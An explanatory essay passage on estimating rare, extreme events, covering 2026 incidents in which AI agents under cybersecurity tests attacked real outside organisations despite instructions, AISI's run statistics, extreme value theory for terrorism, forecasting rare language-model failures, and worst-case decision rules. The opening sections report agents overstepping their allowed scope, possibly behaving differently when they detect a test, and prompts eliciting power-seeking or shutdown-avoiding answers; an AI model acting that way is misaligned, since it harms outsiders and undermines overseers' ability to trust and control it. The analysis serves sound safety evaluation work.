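In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that AI agents had breached its systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human supervision. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents came from one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

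The episode shows that agents under test can attack a real company unconnected to the test, and that a leading developer's precautions can fail to stop them. Laboratories can therefore no longer assume that their tests cannot harm outsiders. The episode does not show how often such attacks happen, because that would require knowing how many comparable tests involved no attack. It is also weak evidence about agents doing ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight, because it happened during a test of hacking ability.

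Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, and in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government statistics portal. These incidents make it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a fluke at one company. But calculating a rate would require knowing how many tests were uneventful. Reports may also cluster because one disclosure prompts other laboratories to search their records.

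### Ten runs out of 122

*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs in which agents using seven different models attempted a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm. The headline of a Scientific American article by Stokel-Walker (2026), "AI agents went 'rogue' again", fairly describes those 10 runs but leaves out the other 112.

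Ten out of 122 is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 14 per cent by a standard formula. The models differed greatly. A single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced two of the 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced the other 17, so it must account for nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
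| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4 to 14% |

The 8 per cent figure therefore depends on which models AISI ran and how often. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, about 26 would have contained unsanctioned actions. The upper limit of 7 per cent for the five other models comes from the rule of three and applies to them as a group. If each had about nine runs, the limit for any one of them would be close to 30 per cent.

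The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs. AISI reports that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left behind. Like Wohlstetter's 51 predictions about Soviet forces, the ten runs are linked, so they carry less information than the same number of independent ones would.

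Even a precise rate would describe only this exercise. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous activity. The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the intended limits. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The public uses models with the filters on, mostly for easier tasks. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

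These differences suggest that the rate in ordinary use is lower, perhaps much lower, but there are far more occasions for it to happen. If the rate were a thousandth of the one in the test, a million long tasks would still produce about 80 cases. Nobody has measured the rate in ordinary use, so the 80 depends on an assumption. An analyst who wants a real estimate needs a sample of ordinary use, including the uneventful sessions.

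The lack of harm is not very reassuring either. The most serious attempt failed because a human reviewer refused to approve malicious code, and AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. An analyst using a downward counterfactual would ask what would have happened if the reviewer had been tired that day. To turn the answer into a probability, as the NRC does for reactors, the analyst would need to know how often reviewers miss such code and how quickly others would catch it.

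### Rerunning an episode

Researchers can restart the same model from the middle of an AI incident, an advantage they don't have with reactor faults or floods. Anthropic did this with the most serious AISI case. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of reruns from one particular point, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

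The 83 per cent is a conditional probability. It applies only to runs that reach the chosen point, just as the NRC's figure applies only to a reactor that has already lost its power supply. If 5 per cent of runs got that far, the attack would occur in about 4 per cent of all runs. Taking 83 per cent as the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks people would be a much larger mistake than quoting the 8 per cent without its conditions.

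Reruns are better than a single episode for testing explanations. Mythos 5 might have attacked because it lacked evidence that its target was real. AISI tested this by giving the model a summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the attacks did not become less frequent. Missing information therefore does not explain the behaviour. A mistaken belief may still have played some part, because the model often concluded, despite the evidence, that its targets were simulated.

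AISI has also used past incidents to design simulations in which no live system is at risk. In tests reported in September, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. These percentages are consistent with 14, 3 and 0 runs out of 48. If AISI did run each model 48 times, then by the rule of three GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's result. The difference between Astra and the other two is much harder to attribute to chance.

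According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks the main limitation is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. It could be more reckless because nothing seems real, or more careful because it suspects someone is watching. AISI adds that evaluators must find failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to do this.

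## Estimating events worse than any yet recorded

Flood engineers, insurers and AI evaluators all have to estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record. Counting past events helps only a little. If no flood in 50 years has risen above four metres, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 per cent on the yearly chance of a five-metre flood, but it gives the same limit for a fifty-metre flood. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, does better because it also uses the sizes of past large floods.

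### Extending the record

The analyst picks a high threshold, discards every event below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the rest exceed it. Extending the curve beyond the largest recorded event gives the chance of a larger one. Suppose 6 per cent of storms pass the threshold, and the curve gives each of these a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The chance that any one storm causes that much damage is 0.06 × 0.001, or 6 in 100,000, and the chance that at least one among 10,000 storms does is 45 per cent.

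This works because the excesses of many different distributions follow nearly the same family of curves once the threshold is high enough. Statisticians call the family the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, events have a maximum size. If ξ is zero, the curve declines exponentially. If ξ is positive, there is no maximum, and for very large excesses the curve behaves like a power law with exponent 1/ξ.

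The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too low, ordinary events determine the shape of the curve, and if it is too high, too few events remain to fit one.

### Thin and heavy tails

A thin tail falls at least as fast as an exponential. Adult height has a thin tail, which is why nobody is four metres tall. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, and the usual example is the power law

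P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−α)

where *x* is the size of an event as a multiple of the threshold. If α is 1.4, 38 per cent of the events above the threshold are more than twice its size. Of the events that reach ten times the threshold, 38 per cent again go past twenty times. With an exponential tail that also starts at 38 per cent, only about 1 in 16,000 of the events that reach ten times the threshold go past twenty.

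A small error in α matters more the further the analyst extrapolates:

| Size as a multiple of the threshold | Chance if α = 1.4 | Chance if α = 1.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.16% | 0.06% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.0016% | 4.0 |

The standard error of an estimated α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of excesses. With 50 excesses and an α of 1.4, the standard error is about 0.2, so a record of that length is too short to distinguish between the two columns.

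### Attacks the size of 11 September

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attack of 11 September 2001 was an outlier compared with the rest of the record. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They measured the attack by the 2,749 deaths in New York and left it out of the data when fitting a curve to the other attacks. The next largest attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

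A power law with an α of about 1.4 fitted well above a threshold of 10 deaths. (Clauset and Woodard give 2.4 because they use the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher.) The New York attack was 275 times the threshold, so the chance that any one attack above the threshold would be that large was 275 to the power −1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Some 1,000 attacks had reached the threshold, so the chance that at least one would be that large was roughly 32 per cent. Clauset and Woodard's fuller calculation gave 30 per cent.

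They measured the uncertainty by drawing 10,000 artificial records at random from the real one and refitting the curve to each. They also let the threshold vary and tried two other curves that eventually fall faster than a power law.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
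| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data which curve was right, so they gave a range of 11 to 35 per cent and concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. When they fitted each type of weapon separately, the overall estimate rose to 56 per cent.

The journal published several replies, each entitled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted the generalized Pareto distribution and raised the death threshold for including an attack. At 10 deaths, they had 853 attacks and estimated the chance of one the size of 11 September at 9 per cent. At 50 deaths, they had 102 attacks and the estimate fell to 1 per cent. At 100 deaths, they had 33 attacks and the estimate was almost zero, because the shape parameter ξ had dropped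 from 0.56 to −0.03 and the tail had become thin. They compared the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms cause most of the rain but tropical storms cause most of the extremes, and doubted that the 853 attacks were comparable to 11 September.

Mohler (2013) found the same weakness in Clauset and Woodard's 37 per cent estimate for explosives. Their method of choosing the threshold gives little weight to the largest attacks, and the power law visibly failed to fit the top 40 to 50. When Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest bombings, the estimate fell to about 4 per cent.

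In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answered that flexible curves are likely to overfit when few events remain, and that only the power law had published explanations of why large attacks should follow it. They conceded that there is no clear statistical way to choose the threshold, since moving it also changes the amount of data. Their account of the dispute seems fair, because 33 attacks are too few to show that the tail is thin and 853 mostly small ones are doubtful evidence that it is heavy.

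The stated ranges may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) applied the same resampling method to simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In two of six set-ups, ranges that should have contained that answer 90 per cent of the time did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time.

### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack of that size in the decade from 2012, this time with 11 September in the data. The result depended heavily on how many deadly attacks there would be:

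| Curve | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year ("status quo") | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No attack in that decade came close, at least in the Institute for Economics & Peace's index. Its *Global Terrorism Index 2024* (2024) describes the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 as the largest since 11 September, and counts 1,210 deaths from terrorism in Israel in all of 2023.

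The absence of such an attack does not refute the forecast, because the status quo figures gave a 54 to 81 per cent chance that none would happen. But terrorism was worse than the status quo for part of the decade. Miller (2015), in *Overview*, counted more than 16,800 attacks in 2014, including those that killed nobody. Violence peaked that year, but there were still 28 per cent more attacks in 2017 than in 2012, according to *Terrorist violence decreases worldwide*, from START, the University of Maryland consortium that keeps the database.

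The deadliest attacks provide stronger evidence. Zenko's *Orlando Massacre and Global Terrorism* reports 28 attacks with more than 100 deaths in 2014. The fitted power law implies six or seven such attacks a year under the status quo scenario. Given 28, it implies about a 24 per cent chance of an attack the size of 11 September that year. No attack of that size occurred, which is mild evidence that the power law was too pessimistic.

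The Hamas attack of October 2023, however, suggests a heavier tail. If the thin-tailed curve that Reich and Porter fitted above 100 deaths were exactly right, only about one in a million of the attacks above that threshold would kill 1,200 people. If ξ were instead 0.25, the top of their range, the figure would be between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. But the attack was arguably closer to an act of war and belongs on a different list. Schoenberg (2013) warned that people draw the line between terrorism and war according to their politics, and that it is hard to say where one event ends and the next begins.

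### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They may test a model on a thousand queries before the public sends it billions, so a failure that affects one query in a million will probably not appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures.

If a model gives harmless answers to all thousand queries in a test, an analyst has nothing to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. One query may draw a harmful answer once in 100 tries and another once in a million, even if both got harmless answers in the test. An analyst can fit a curve to the largest of these probabilities, which form the tail of the distribution.

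Their "Gumbel-tail" method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory implies that, for a broad class of distributions, these points lie close to a straight line, which the analyst then extends. Suppose one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 0.01 per cent and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 per cent. Between those two points −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and on a straight line it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a *p* of about 0.6 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 2 per cent.

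Jones and colleagues compared this with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine the tail. In their main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the tail to 100 to 1,000 of these and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a set probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

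| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. However, 72 per cent of the Gumbel-tail forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of the average. The log-normal method also erred more often in the dangerous direction, underestimating the worst query 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel-tail method.

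For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query in this test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The researchers also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and log-normal forecasts by 12. Forecasts are most needed when no test prompt has made the bad answer more likely than not. In those cases the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 points for the Gumbel-tail forecasts and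 18 for the log-normal ones.

Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, though they expect the method to extend to billions. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores, which among 1,000 queries cover only one factor of ten in rarity. A forecast for 90,000 queries extends that line by almost two more factors of ten, and a forecast for a billion extends it by six.

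### When the highest test scores mislead

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the Gumbel-tail forecast goes wrong. Part of the error comes from noise in the ten highest scores, which on average makes the forecast too high. This may be why the method tended to overestimate, and more so at longer range, when Jones and colleagues used it to choose between models for generating attacks. Error also arises when the true tail curves away from the fitted line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

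The most worrying error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries will almost certainly contain none of these, but ten billion queries after deployment will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common queries is only weakly related to its behaviour on the rare kind, no method that uses only common queries can predict how it will respond to the rare ones.

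Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues used a single method to generate the queries about each substance in their main test, so those queries probably varied less than real prompts do, which would have made them easier to forecast.

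The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps. A model could also become predictable by becoming reliably dangerous, so a query influenced the training only when that lowered its risk. The results are encouraging, but someone still has to supply the rare kinds of query used in training.

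### Sampling the tail directly

An analyst can avoid some of this extrapolation by making rare outputs more common, then correcting for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each was 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is (50/1,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Brute-force sampling would need about 10,000 answers to produce one harmful answer on average. In their tests, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

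A model that refuses a harmful request in its most likely answer may still comply in another. In a brute-force test, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It complied with 1.6 per cent of them when they took only its most likely answer, but with 74 per cent at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

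Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare, extreme responses from a model's answers alone. This is useful because outsiders usually cannot alter a commercial model's activations. Their method, RareTrap, generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and changes them slightly to find worse ones, while tracking how rare each stage is. If it keeps the top tenth twice, and a fifth of the last batch crosses the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. Eshra and colleagues applied it to answers that are far too long or repetitive, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

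The probability applies to the random prompts, which RareTrap builds from a separate model's vocabulary. When Eshra and colleagues changed that model, the estimates changed substantially. They present their figures as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

### What breaks the extrapolation

Extending a tail from test results to real use assumes that the same process produces both. New users, tasks and tools all change the process, and a model that detects a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Terrorism changed even within the record that Clauset and Woodard used, with deadly attacks rising from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In an older example from White (2013), assassins killed three of the ten US presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. Someone forecasting in 1902 from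 the previous 40 years would have expected five such deaths in the twentieth century, but there was one.

The standard calculations also treat events as independent. Dependence makes the usual error range too narrow, as with the linked runs in AISI's exercise, and makes disasters cluster. Schoenberg compares terrorist attacks to earthquakes, which trigger aftershocks. With language models, one user can publish a query that causes a failure and thousands can copy it the same day, so a failure that seemed to occur once in a million queries may come to make up a noticeable share of them.

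The calculation is even less accurate when an adversary searches for rare dangerous answers. Suppose one random query in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer. Someone sending random queries would need about 100,000 attempts on average. Someone using RareTrap's method, which keeps the most promising tenth of 200 queries and varies those, could get a dangerous answer in five rounds, or about 1,000 attempts. The rate for random queries therefore does not predict what this person will find. Jones and colleagues tested misuse only by attackers who do not adapt, so their error figures do not cover this case.

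### The worst observed case as a lower bound

The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. If the queries in test and use are independent draws from the same source, a million queries in use have a 99.9 per cent chance of including one that produces worse behaviour than any of 1,000 test queries. The calculation is the same as for the costliest attack in the invented example. Testers can raise the bound by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model fail. A failure found this way proves that such a failure is possible, but testers can't estimate its probability unless they kept track of how rare their inputs were.

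A lower bound on a model's capabilities does not establish a minimum for the harm it will cause, because the testers may have switched off the filters, as AISI did, or the grading software may have misclassified a harmless answer as dangerous.

An upper bound has to come from knowledge outside the record. Mohler calculated that, for about 1,000 attacks above the threshold, the fitted power law gives a 5 per cent chance that the largest kills more than 12,000 people and a 1 per cent chance that it kills more than 37,000. He asked whether an attack with knives or guns could kill that many. If not, the curve becomes wrong for those weapons well before it reaches such numbers, and an analyst can cut it off at the point where it does.

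## When to act on the worst case

Even a good estimate of the worst case doesn't settle what to do about it. Frightened decision-makers can easily act as if something will happen just because it could, without asking what a precaution costs or whether it could cause harm.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks, US Vice-President Dick Cheney, the director of the CIA and the national security adviser discussed whether Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He reportedly added that the issue was the response, not the analysis. The position became known as the one percent doctrine, after the title of Suskind's book. In *Nightmare Scenario*, Evans (2012)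 repeats Suskind's account but writes only that Cheney "is said to have" held this view.

The suspicion had some basis, because two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden a few months earlier. The doctrine is a fair test of worst-case reasoning because the harm would have been enormous, the possibility was real, and nobody could reliably estimate how likely it was.

### Schneier's four objections

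Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, gives four reasons why worst-case thinking leads to bad decisions. The doctrine is a clear example of such thinking, though his critique does not mention it.

One problem with treating an unlikely threat as certain is that it can justify a response that does more harm than it prevents on average. Suppose a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people, and a war that was sure to prevent it would kill 50,000. If the bomb is certain, the war saves 50,000 lives on balance. If the bomb has a 1 per cent chance, the war prevents 1,000 deaths on average and causes 50,000. Questioning scientists suspected of helping the terrorists does little harm, so it makes sense at 1 per cent or far below it. Someone who treats the 1 per cent chance as a certainty will approve both responses, although only the questioning is justified.

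Schneier also accuses worst-case thinkers of begging the question by assuming that anyone who proposes an action must prove the nightmare impossible. Nobody can prove that, however long the record without a disaster. Some versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for guarding against serious harm before there is proof of it, do shift the burden of proof. A statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, places the burden on the proponent of a risky activity instead of the public. AI developers also shift it when they restrict a model because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Schneier himself thinks that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. That is a much lighter demand than proving a disaster impossible, but it favours the status quo, which can also be dangerous.

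His next objection is that worst-case thinking can support opposite policies. If the United States did not invade Iraq, Saddam Hussein might have nuclear weapons and use them. If it did invade, the war might destabilise the Middle East and kill a great many people. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes the same complaint about the strong precautionary principle, which he says "leads in no directions at all" because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. The objection applies to anyone who considers the worst case on only one side. But the two worst cases may not be equally likely or equally bad, and a planner who compares them may find that one is much worse.

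Finally, Schneier argues that worst-case thinking turns ignorance into a reason to act. He cites Donald Rumsfeld, US defence secretary at the time of the Iraq war, who said that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". How far that is true depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose there is an even chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and that inspectors would find an existing programme 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that it exists falls to 17 per cent. If inspectors would find it only 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 47 per cent.

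The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012) adds two criticisms of the one percent doctrine. If the one percent is pure conjecture, the figure is meaningless, because the true probability could be anywhere between zero and certainty. And when officials choose the response before the analysis, analysts come under pressure to justify it. For example, a government that has already spent billions on a fence will not welcome a report that nobody was planning to climb it. The Soufan Center still accepts that a small chance of a nuclear attack can be a good reason to consider every preventive measure.

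Schneier's critique works well against people who treat a remote possibility as certain, but it is much less useful to a minister who admits that the threat is uncertain and wants to know how much to spend on countering it.

### Three decision rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such a choice. Under *maximin*, the planner picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, the planner compares each option with the best choice in the same circumstances. The shortfall is the regret, and the planner picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Under *expected loss*, the planner multiplies each of an option's possible losses by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total.

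Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 1,000. Preparing for it costs 100 and cuts the loss to 200. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Loss if attacked | Loss if not attacked | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 + 200*p* |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 1,000*p* |

A planner who uses maximin prepares, because her worst possible loss is then 300 instead of 1,000. A planner who uses minimax regret also prepares, because her greatest possible regret is then the 100 wasted if no attack comes, compared with 700 if she does nothing and is attacked. Neither needs to know the probability of attack, *p*. A planner who uses expected loss prepares only if *p* is above 12.5 per cent, the point at which 100 + 200*p* falls below 1,000*p*.

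The three rules differ in how much the planner can spend. Preparation prevents a loss of 800, and under maximin she would pay up to 800 for it, as if the attack were certain. Under minimax regret she would pay up to 400, as if the chance were even. Under expected loss she would pay up to 800 times the probability, or 8 if the chance is 1 per cent. In this table, maximin gives the same result as the one percent doctrine, and at that probability both set a limit 100 times higher than expected loss does.

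Now suppose that an attack would cause a loss of 100,000 and that preparation, which still costs 100, would cut that loss to 20,000. The break-even probability falls to 100/80,000, or 0.125 per cent. At a 1 per cent chance of attack, preparation is worth up to 800, so the planner should buy it. Cheney's conclusion can therefore be right when the possible loss is huge and the response is cheap. His reasoning is still wrong, because the planner can reach the same conclusion without treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty.

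Expected loss is harder to apply at such low probabilities. The planner has to know whether the chance is above or below one in 800. By the rule of three, she would need about 2,400 uneventful trials to be confident that it is below, and few threats have a record that long. This is the main reason some philosophers want a rule that works without probabilities.

### When the precaution can cause a disaster

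So far the precaution has cost money and done no other harm. A preventive war is different, because it may go badly whether or not the threat was real. Suppose that a war costs 100 and reduces the loss from 1,000 to 200, as before, but adds a further 2,000 if it goes badly:

| Option | Threat real, war goes well | Threat real, war goes badly | No threat, war goes well | No threat, war goes badly |
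|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to war | 300 | 2,300 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Stay out | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The worst outcome of going to war is now 2,300, against 1,000 for staying out, so maximin favours staying out. Minimax regret does too, because the greatest possible regret is 2,100 for a war that is unnecessary and goes badly, against 700 for staying out. Under expected loss, the answer depends on the chance that the threat is real and the chance that the war goes badly. If the war has a 10 per cent chance of going badly, the government should fight only if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 37.5 per cent. At 35 per cent, it should not fight even if the threat is certain.

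People who use the worst case to argue for war have usually left out the two columns of the table in which the war goes badly. When those columns are included, maximin, which had supported preparation, supports restraint instead. If staying out could also lead to a loss of 2,300, maximin would not favour either option, and the government would have to decide on other grounds.

Less dramatic precautions can also do harm. Evans argues that long security queues at American airports led more people to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying, and that thousands of them died as a result.

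The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has described a case in which it is unclear which option is the cautious one. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would help. One group thinks it will save the lake, another that the lake will recover anyway, and another that the lake will die whatever anyone does. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5, the losses are:

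| Option | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Under maximin, people leave the lake alone because treating it could end in a dead lake and sick animals. Under minimax regret, they treat it because their maximum regret would be 5, compared with 7 if they did nothing and the treatment would have worked. Hansson favours maximin because, he argues, precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people would miss. Under expected loss, people should treat the lake if the treatment has more than a 5/12 chance of working, or about 42 per cent. The advice "better safe than sorry" does not settle the choice, since people disagree about which option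 is safe.

### Harsanyi's objection and Gardiner's conditions

The economist John Harsanyi criticised maximin in 1975, in a dispute with the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she has to take the dull job, however safe flying is. Harsanyi thought that people should instead use the best probabilities they have, even rough personal ones. His view is strengthened by the fact that planners cannot really avoid probabilities. A planner who declines to spend 100 in the first table is acting as if the chance of attack were below 12.5 per cent, even if she never states a probability.

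Rawls had never recommended maximin for every decision. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, used his criteria in 2006 to limit it to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can know them only very insecurely.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
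4. The outcomes are realistic, meaning that the threat is credible.

The Chicago job example does not meet the first two conditions, because the New Yorker can look up how safe flying is and cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner's own everyday example is insurance. A family that insures its house gives up money it will hardly miss to avoid a loss it could not bear. He thinks climate change is similar, and that people who argue about climate precautions mostly disagree over whether the conditions hold.

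The one percent doctrine meets these conditions poorly. If the 1 percent was a real estimate, the first condition fails, and the government should have used the figure as a probability. If it was only a figure of speech, officials needed other evidence that the threat was credible. Preventive war also doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because it can have unacceptable outcomes too. Questioning the scientists fits the conditions much better.

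Other philosophers doubt that any single principle can determine when to act on the worst case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle matches people's intuitions about caution, and points to the practices of navigators, which nobody can rank from weak to strong. Martin Peterson proved that certain precise versions of the principle contradict other criteria for good decisions. Defenders of the principle replied that his proofs did not apply when probabilities are unknown or outcomes are hard to compare, but Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the proofs to both situations. A planner who adopts one of these versions therefore has to give up another criterion that seemed reasonable.

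### Irreversible harm and heavy tails

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), accepts narrower ones that call for extra precautions when a harm is catastrophic or cannot be undone. He argues that if regulators do not yet know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

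The value of such an option can be calculated from the figures in the first table. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, slightly too low to justify preparing now. The planner can pay 20 to keep the ability to prepare next year for the same cost of 100, by which time she will know whether the attack is coming. Her expected loss is then 20 plus 10 per cent of 300, or 50, compared with 100 if she does nothing and 120 if she prepares at once. The option is the best choice here, and it remains better than doing nothing as long as the chance of attack is above about 3 per cent. It is worthless if the attack comes before she has the information.

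Heavy tails give another reason to take extreme outcomes seriously. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.4, close to the one that fitted terrorist attacks, events more than 100 times the threshold make up only 0.16 per cent of all events but cause about 16 per cent of the expected harm. With an exponent of 1.1, they make up 0.6 per cent of events and cause 63 per cent of the harm. In the second case, a planner who dismissed such events as too unlikely would ignore most of the expected harm.

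If the exponent is 1 or lower, the expected loss is infinite and the break-even calculation no longer works. The planner has to set a maximum loss, such as the whole population of a country, and that choice may largely determine the answer. A heavy tail is not always a reason to act, though. The death tolls of wars also have a heavy tail, so a government that cites the tail of terrorism deaths as a reason to fight should also count the tail of war deaths.

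### Giving the worst case extra weight

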